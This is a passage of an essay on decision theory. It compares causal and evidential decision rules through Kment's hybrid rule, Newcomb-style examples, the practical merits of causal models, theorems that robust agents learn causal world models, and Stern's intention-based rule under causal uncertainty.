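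A causal theorist might try to avoid the problem by changing what she holds fixed when she supposes that she acts differently. In a deterministic world, a different act requires either a different past or a violation of the laws. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, notes that many philosophers expect either option to cause trouble for CDT, and is not persuaded by Gallow's attempt to avoid both. Kment gives examples. If the past is held fixed and the laws are violated, CDT can never prefer asserting a well-supported deterministic theory to denying it, since a different act would have made the theory false. If the laws are held fixed and the past varies slightly, CDT gets that case and the first bet right but fails on a similar bet about what yesterday's actual state made inevitable.

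Kment's solution is to ask how good the outcome would be if the agent performed the act and everything her decision doesn't affect were as it actually is. The agent evaluates each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If raising her arm is compatible with the past and the laws, then the past and the laws did not make keeping it down inevitable, so raising it is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, keeping it down is worth $1.

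This leads to a rule that combines the two theories. If the unaffected facts determine the act, assuming that an act is compatible with them is informative about what they are, and the agent should evaluate it as EDT does. If they leave the act open, the assumption gives her no such information and she should evaluate it as CDT does. When she is unsure, she takes a weighted average:

value of a = w × (evidential value of a) + (1 − w) × (causal value of a),

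where w reflects how strongly she believes that facts outside her influence determine what she does.

Kment's theory therefore agrees with CDT about some versions of Newcomb's problem and disagrees about others. An agent who is certain that nothing outside her influence determines her choice takes both boxes, and one who is certain that something does takes one box. To see how sensitive the rule is in between, suppose that w is the same for both options and that the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not the choice is determined. The evidential part favours one box by $979,000 and the causal part favours both by $1,000, so one-boxing is better if

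979,000w > 1,000(1 − w),

which means that w is greater than about 0.001. On these assumptions, an agent who thinks there is even a 1% chance that her choice is determined should take one box.

This rule needs no backward arrows and no suppositions about false mathematics, and it avoids the certain loss on Ahmed's bet. Its drawback is that two people who face the same predictor, with the same record of success, may have to choose differently because they disagree about determinism. Kment accepts that the dominance argument for two-boxing fails when the act is determined, and he offers a restricted dominance principle. A convinced determinist must also use the evidential rule in the smoking lesion case, so she needs something like the tickle defence to justify smoking. Kment leaves Egan's case of the button that kills psychopaths, another problem for CDT, to later work.

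## Are causal models the better language for making decisions?

An agent who conditions on an intervention node gets the same probabilities as one who uses a causal model, and some causal models support taking one box. Neither language, then, commits its user to one side's conclusions. Some defenders of causal models accept this and claim only that causal models suit decisions better than bare joint distributions do. They have to defend this claim on practical grounds: how much the agent must write down, which mistakes are easy to make in each language, and how much of her model she can keep when circumstances change.

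One such defender compares the choice to choosing a programming language. Almost any general-purpose language can compute whatever another can, but a task that takes one line in a suitable language may take a page in another. On this view, evidential agents can reproduce causal reasoning only by laboriously encoding it, so people making decisions should use causal models from the start.

The same writer admits that the comparison may also count against causal models. Programmers joke about a colleague who knows only Blub, a language of middling power. He can see what weaker languages lack, but a stronger one seems to him full of odd features he has never needed. Someone content with causal models may likewise see a richer language for decisions as needlessly complicated. The writer therefore asks advocates of new decision theories to show what their theories can express that a causal model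 can't. The logical arrows of functional decision theory are one candidate, but nobody yet has general rules for using them.

### How much the agent has to write down

Causal models need few numbers because they assume many independences, but an evidential agent who accepts the same independences needs just as few. A better argument from economy is that causal models let an agent think about less of the world. Each of Lewis's causal hypotheses specifies how everything she cares about depends on her acts, which is more than any human being could hold in mind. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, replaces these hypotheses with graphs of the few variables that the agent considers relevant. In the smoking lesion problem, she can leave out the steps by which the lesion leads to cancer, and any other cause that affects only one of her variables,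 but she has to include any common cause of two of them, because it would produce a correlation that her graph otherwise wouldn't explain.

This condition is demanding. Stern grants that people often overlook common causes. He thinks an ideal agent would include every variable she suspects is a common cause, and divide her confidence between graphs in which it is one and graphs in which it isn't. An evidentialist has a similar problem in deciding what else to condition on, but a causal reasoner at least knows what kind of fact she is looking for.

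The defender who compared the two to programming languages also thinks that it is much harder to express a causal relation in evidential terms than a correlation in causal terms. A causal reasoner can record a bare correlation by joining two variables with a line that has no arrowhead. But that line doesn't show what would happen if someone set one of the variables, so it doesn't help with a decision. To decide, the causal reasoner has to consider every way the arrows might run, and there are 3 possible graphs for two variables, 25 for three, 543 for four and 29,281 for five. Causal models save work for someone who already knows roughly what causes what.

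### Which mistakes each language invites

Defenders of causal models complain that EDT has no safeguard against using the wrong kind of data, whereas many programming languages won't run an instruction that, for example, adds a number to a name. An agent can put statistics about other people's choices into EDT's formula and get an answer whether or not those statistics apply to her.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, show how easily this happens. Suppose a market forecasts a city's unemployment rate on the condition that the council builds a stadium, and again on the condition that it doesn't. With invented numbers, unemployment will be 4% if the economy is strong and 8% if it is weak, and each is equally likely. The stadium makes no difference. Councils build stadiums 80% of the time when they expect a strong economy and 20% of the time otherwise. The correct forecasts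 are then

with a stadium: 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%

without one: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 8% = 7.2%.

A councillor who reads these as the effects of her vote will support a useless stadium. The traders have made no error. They forecast what happens when councils build for their usual reasons, but she needs to know what will happen if this council builds because of the forecast. P(unemployment | stadium) doesn't distinguish between the two cases. If she has to write P(unemployment | do(stadium)), she must ask what normally leads councils to build, and she will then see that the expected rate is 6% either way.

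The safeguard is limited, because a councillor who forgets the economy in her causal model will draw a single arrow from stadium to unemployment and get 4.8% and 7.2% again. But by drawing the model this way, she has claimed that nothing influences both the stadium and unemployment, and a colleague can see and dispute that claim. The evidential calculation relies on a similar assumption, that her vote is related to the economy in the same way as other councils' votes, but she can complete it without stating this assumption.

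Causal models also make some mistakes easier. The gambler who compares the two slot machines' do-probabilities for the whole population overlooks the evidence from her own inclination. And someone used to cutting the arrows into an act may cut them without asking whether a predictor can foresee that act too. In most practical problems, people are more likely to misapply statistics than to meet such a predictor. That is a reason to prefer causal notation as a habit, but not a reason to think that EDT recommends the stadium.

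### What carries over when circumstances change

A causal model describes a separate mechanism for each variable, so the agent can replace one mechanism and keep the rest. Suppose rain makes a commuter's road more likely to be congested, and congestion makes her more likely to be late. A new bus lane then reduces congestion. A network can represent her beliefs in causal order, from rain to congestion to lateness, but a network with both arrows reversed fits the same joint distribution.

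| | Before the bus lane | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal order** | | |
| Rain | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Congestion, if it rains | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Congestion, if it is dry | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Late, if the road is congested | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Late, if the road is clear | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Reverse order** | | |
| Late | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Congestion, if she is late | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Congestion, if she is on time | 0.31 | 0.12 |
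| Rain, if the road is congested | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Rain, if the road is clear | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The bus lane changes two of the five numbers in the causal order and all five in the reverse order. Suppose the commuter loses 10 units of utility if she is late and 3 if she leaves early, which makes sure that she is on time. On a rainy day, her risk of being late if she left at the usual time used to be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, so she left early. Once she hears the new congestion figures, she can calculate that the risk is now 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 and leave at the usual time. She doesn't need new data on how often she is late.

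She can't be sure from her old data that a congested road will delay her as often as before, because the bus lane might have made the remaining congestion worse. She has to know what the lane does, and an evidentialist with the same knowledge can make the same calculation. The example supports organising beliefs by mechanism, which people can do whichever decision rule they follow.

The agent may not know what has changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses this in POMDPs, a standard type of decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world. It represents every possible change as an intervention on a single causal model. The agent has one set of probabilities that covers both the hidden state and the change, and standard planning methods still work. The agent thus uses the two languages together, describing the changes in causal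 terms but treating them like any other uncertain facts.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for a wide class of problems, an agent cannot adapt to a large set of such changes without causal knowledge. If the agent has low regret after every change in the set, meaning that it does almost as well as the best possible agent each time, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment from its choices alone. The approximation becomes exact as regret approaches zero. At higher regret, the observer may miss weak causal relations.

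The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision has no effect on the parts of the environment that matter to its utility, as when someone makes a diagnosis or a bet.
- Different environments call for different decisions.
- The agent does well after any change that fixes or alters a variable without regard to the others, and after any random mixture of such changes. It may know which change has occurred.
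- The environment is not one of the rare, finely balanced ones in which a variable influences the outcome without ever affecting expected utility.

The forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the result by working backwards from utility. To keep utility high despite disturbances, an agent must know how the direct causes of utility affect utility, how other variables affect those causes, and so on.

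An agent's choices can reveal this knowledge, as the exercise survey illustrates. A model in which exercise improves people's mood fits the survey as well as one in which a good mood makes people exercise. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether a person is in a good mood, after someone has made everybody exercise and put a known share of people, chosen at random, in a low mood. If exercise improves mood, 80% of the others are in a good mood, so the agent should bet on a good mood until the known share reaches 37.5%. If exercise has no effect, only 60% of the others are in a good mood, and she should switch at about 16.7%. An observer can tell from the switching point which model she is relying on. In their proof, Richens and Everitt find many such points and use them to recover every arrow and probability upstream of utility.

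Since the survey can't show the direction of causation, an agent who always switches at the right point must have learned that direction elsewhere. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough for low regret, even if the agent's goals change.

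Later results relax some of the assumptions. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves things around a factory.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goals and leave the environment unchanged. The agent must choose in advance between two goals, such as seeing an action succeed at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which its choice changes reveals how likely the action is to succeed. If the true probability is one half, and the agent does as well as possible on every goal with up to 101 steps, its choices reveal that probability to within about 0.07. If it achieves these goals only half as often as the best possible agent, its choices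 still reveal it to within 0.1. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires low regret only on average and allows the agent to choose at random. Under these conditions, an observer can still recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes, but not what would have happened in a particular case if the agent had acted differently.

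These theorems are about what an agent must have learned, and they don't show which decision rule is correct. Richens and Everitt define expected utility with the do-operator, so they assume the causal rule. In their setting the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so nobody in it forecasts her choice. An evidential agent who sees no connection between her bets and other people's moods would switch at the same points as a causal agent, and the theorem would apply to her too. Nayebi's causal result also assumes that choosing an action amounts, at least approximately, to intervening on it. That assumption is harmless for most machines and tasks, but it is what the two sides disagree about in Newcomb's problem.

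The theorems show that the agent's choices contain the same information as a causal model, but not that the agent thinks in causal graphs. It could store that information as a set of conditional probabilities and independences. The theorems support the claim that an adaptable agent needs causal knowledge, which is compatible with EDT.

### What the evidential language offers

Evidentialists don't have to say what causation is. A causal theorist can reply that she understands causation well enough to use it, as people did long before anyone tried to define it. But her theory is unclear wherever causation is, including on whether a decision can count as an intervention when a predictor has foreseen it.

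Conditional probabilities also apply to logical facts. An agent can treat her own choice as evidence of what her exact copy will do, without drawing arrows from mathematical facts or supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true. However, standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an evidentialist who is uncertain about mathematics needs an extended theory. Such a theory is easier to develop than one of what would follow if arithmetic were different.

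An evidentialist can also treat the causal graph as uncertain. She gives each possible graph a probability and updates it on experiments, expert opinion and other relevant evidence. Causal theorists can do this too, but they then have to decide what to do when the agent's own act is part of the evidence.

### Deciding when the graph is uncertain

Stern's rule from the first section weights each causal hypothesis by its unconditional probability, even if the agent's act is evidence about which one is true. In the case he uses to argue for this, the agent knows the graph but not the exact probabilities. He thinks a rational agent should see her act as evidence about the hypotheses and still disregard that evidence when she chooses.

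The same problem arises when the graph is unknown. In a variant of the exercise and mood example, exercise improves some people's mood and not others'. As before, a good mood adds 10 units of utility and exercising subtracts 1. A quarter of people who think about the survey decide to exercise, and it improves the mood of half of them. It would have improved the mood of only a tenth of those who decide against it. Some unnoticed bodily sense may be influencing their decisions. Before she decides, the agent's probability that exercise would improve her mood is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2.

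| | Value if exercise works for her | Value if it doesn't | Average with unconditional weights | Average with weights given the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 7 | 5 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Don't exercise | 4 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Under Stern's rule she stays at home. Under EDT she exercises, because deciding to exercise is good evidence that it will work. This is the smoking lesion problem with the causal graph in place of the lesion. A causal theorist will point out that this group would average 5.4 if everyone exercised and 5.6 if nobody did. An evidentialist can answer with the tickle defence. If she notices which way she is inclined before she decides, her probability that exercise works for her becomes 0.5 or 0.1, depending on the inclination, and on either theory she should follow it. People who did this would average 5.85. If she can't notice her inclination, the theories still disagree,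 even though she has described the whole problem with causal models.

Stern also considers an agent who isn't sure whether her decision is an intervention. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, she can be certain that it isn't. Suppose the predictor is right 95% of the time and errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent can't control the air pressure, so nothing she decides will make her an exception, and Stern thinks she should take one box. He argues that she still has a real decision to make, because she doesn't yet know what she will do.

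An agent who is unsure whether she is intervening might average the causal and evidential values of each option, as Kment does for agents who are unsure about determinism. With a 95% accurate predictor, she would then take both boxes only if she were more than about 99.9% confident that she was intervening. Stern rejects this simple average because it can count correlations that the agent knows to be irrelevant. In his example, Moriah wants to dye her skin yellow for Halloween. Yellowish skin is correlated with fatigue, because iron deficiency causes both, and with being unpopular at school, because an obsession with Halloween causes both. Moriah knows that her iron level doesn't influence her plans, but she suspects that an obsession might. She should therefore consider only the correlation with unpopularity, but the simple average gives some weight to both.

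Stern's solution is to add the agent's intention to each graph as a variable of its own. She calculates

EU(a) = Σ_K P(K) Σ_o P(o | she intends a, K) U(o).

This rule gives the same result as intervening if nothing else in the model causes the agent's intention, but if a lesion or an obsession influences her intention, the intention is evidence about that cause. An agent who follows the rule won't press Egan's button if she is sure that only a psychopath would press it. Stern accepts that she may also have to give up smoking if the lesion might be influencing her intention. She uses causal graphs throughout but reaches conclusions usually associated with EDT.

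The rule still differs from EDT in using P(K) rather than P(K | she intends a). Her intention can be evidence about the variables in a graph, but not about which graph is true. This is hard to justify, because an agent can often describe the same uncertainty either as a variable within a graph or as uncertainty between graphs. Suppose that the lesion influences her intention in the version of the lesion problem where smoking is slightly protective. If the lesion is a variable in her graph, intending to smoke is evidence that she has it, so under the rule she should not smoke. If she instead treats "I have the lesion" and "I don't" as two causal hypotheses, their weights stay at 0.5 each and under the rule she should smoke. Stern could reply that the lesion is a common cause and therefore belongs in the graph. That settles how to treat the lesion but not the exercise example, where the unknown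 fact is which way the arrow runs, because no graph has a variable for the direction of its own arrows.
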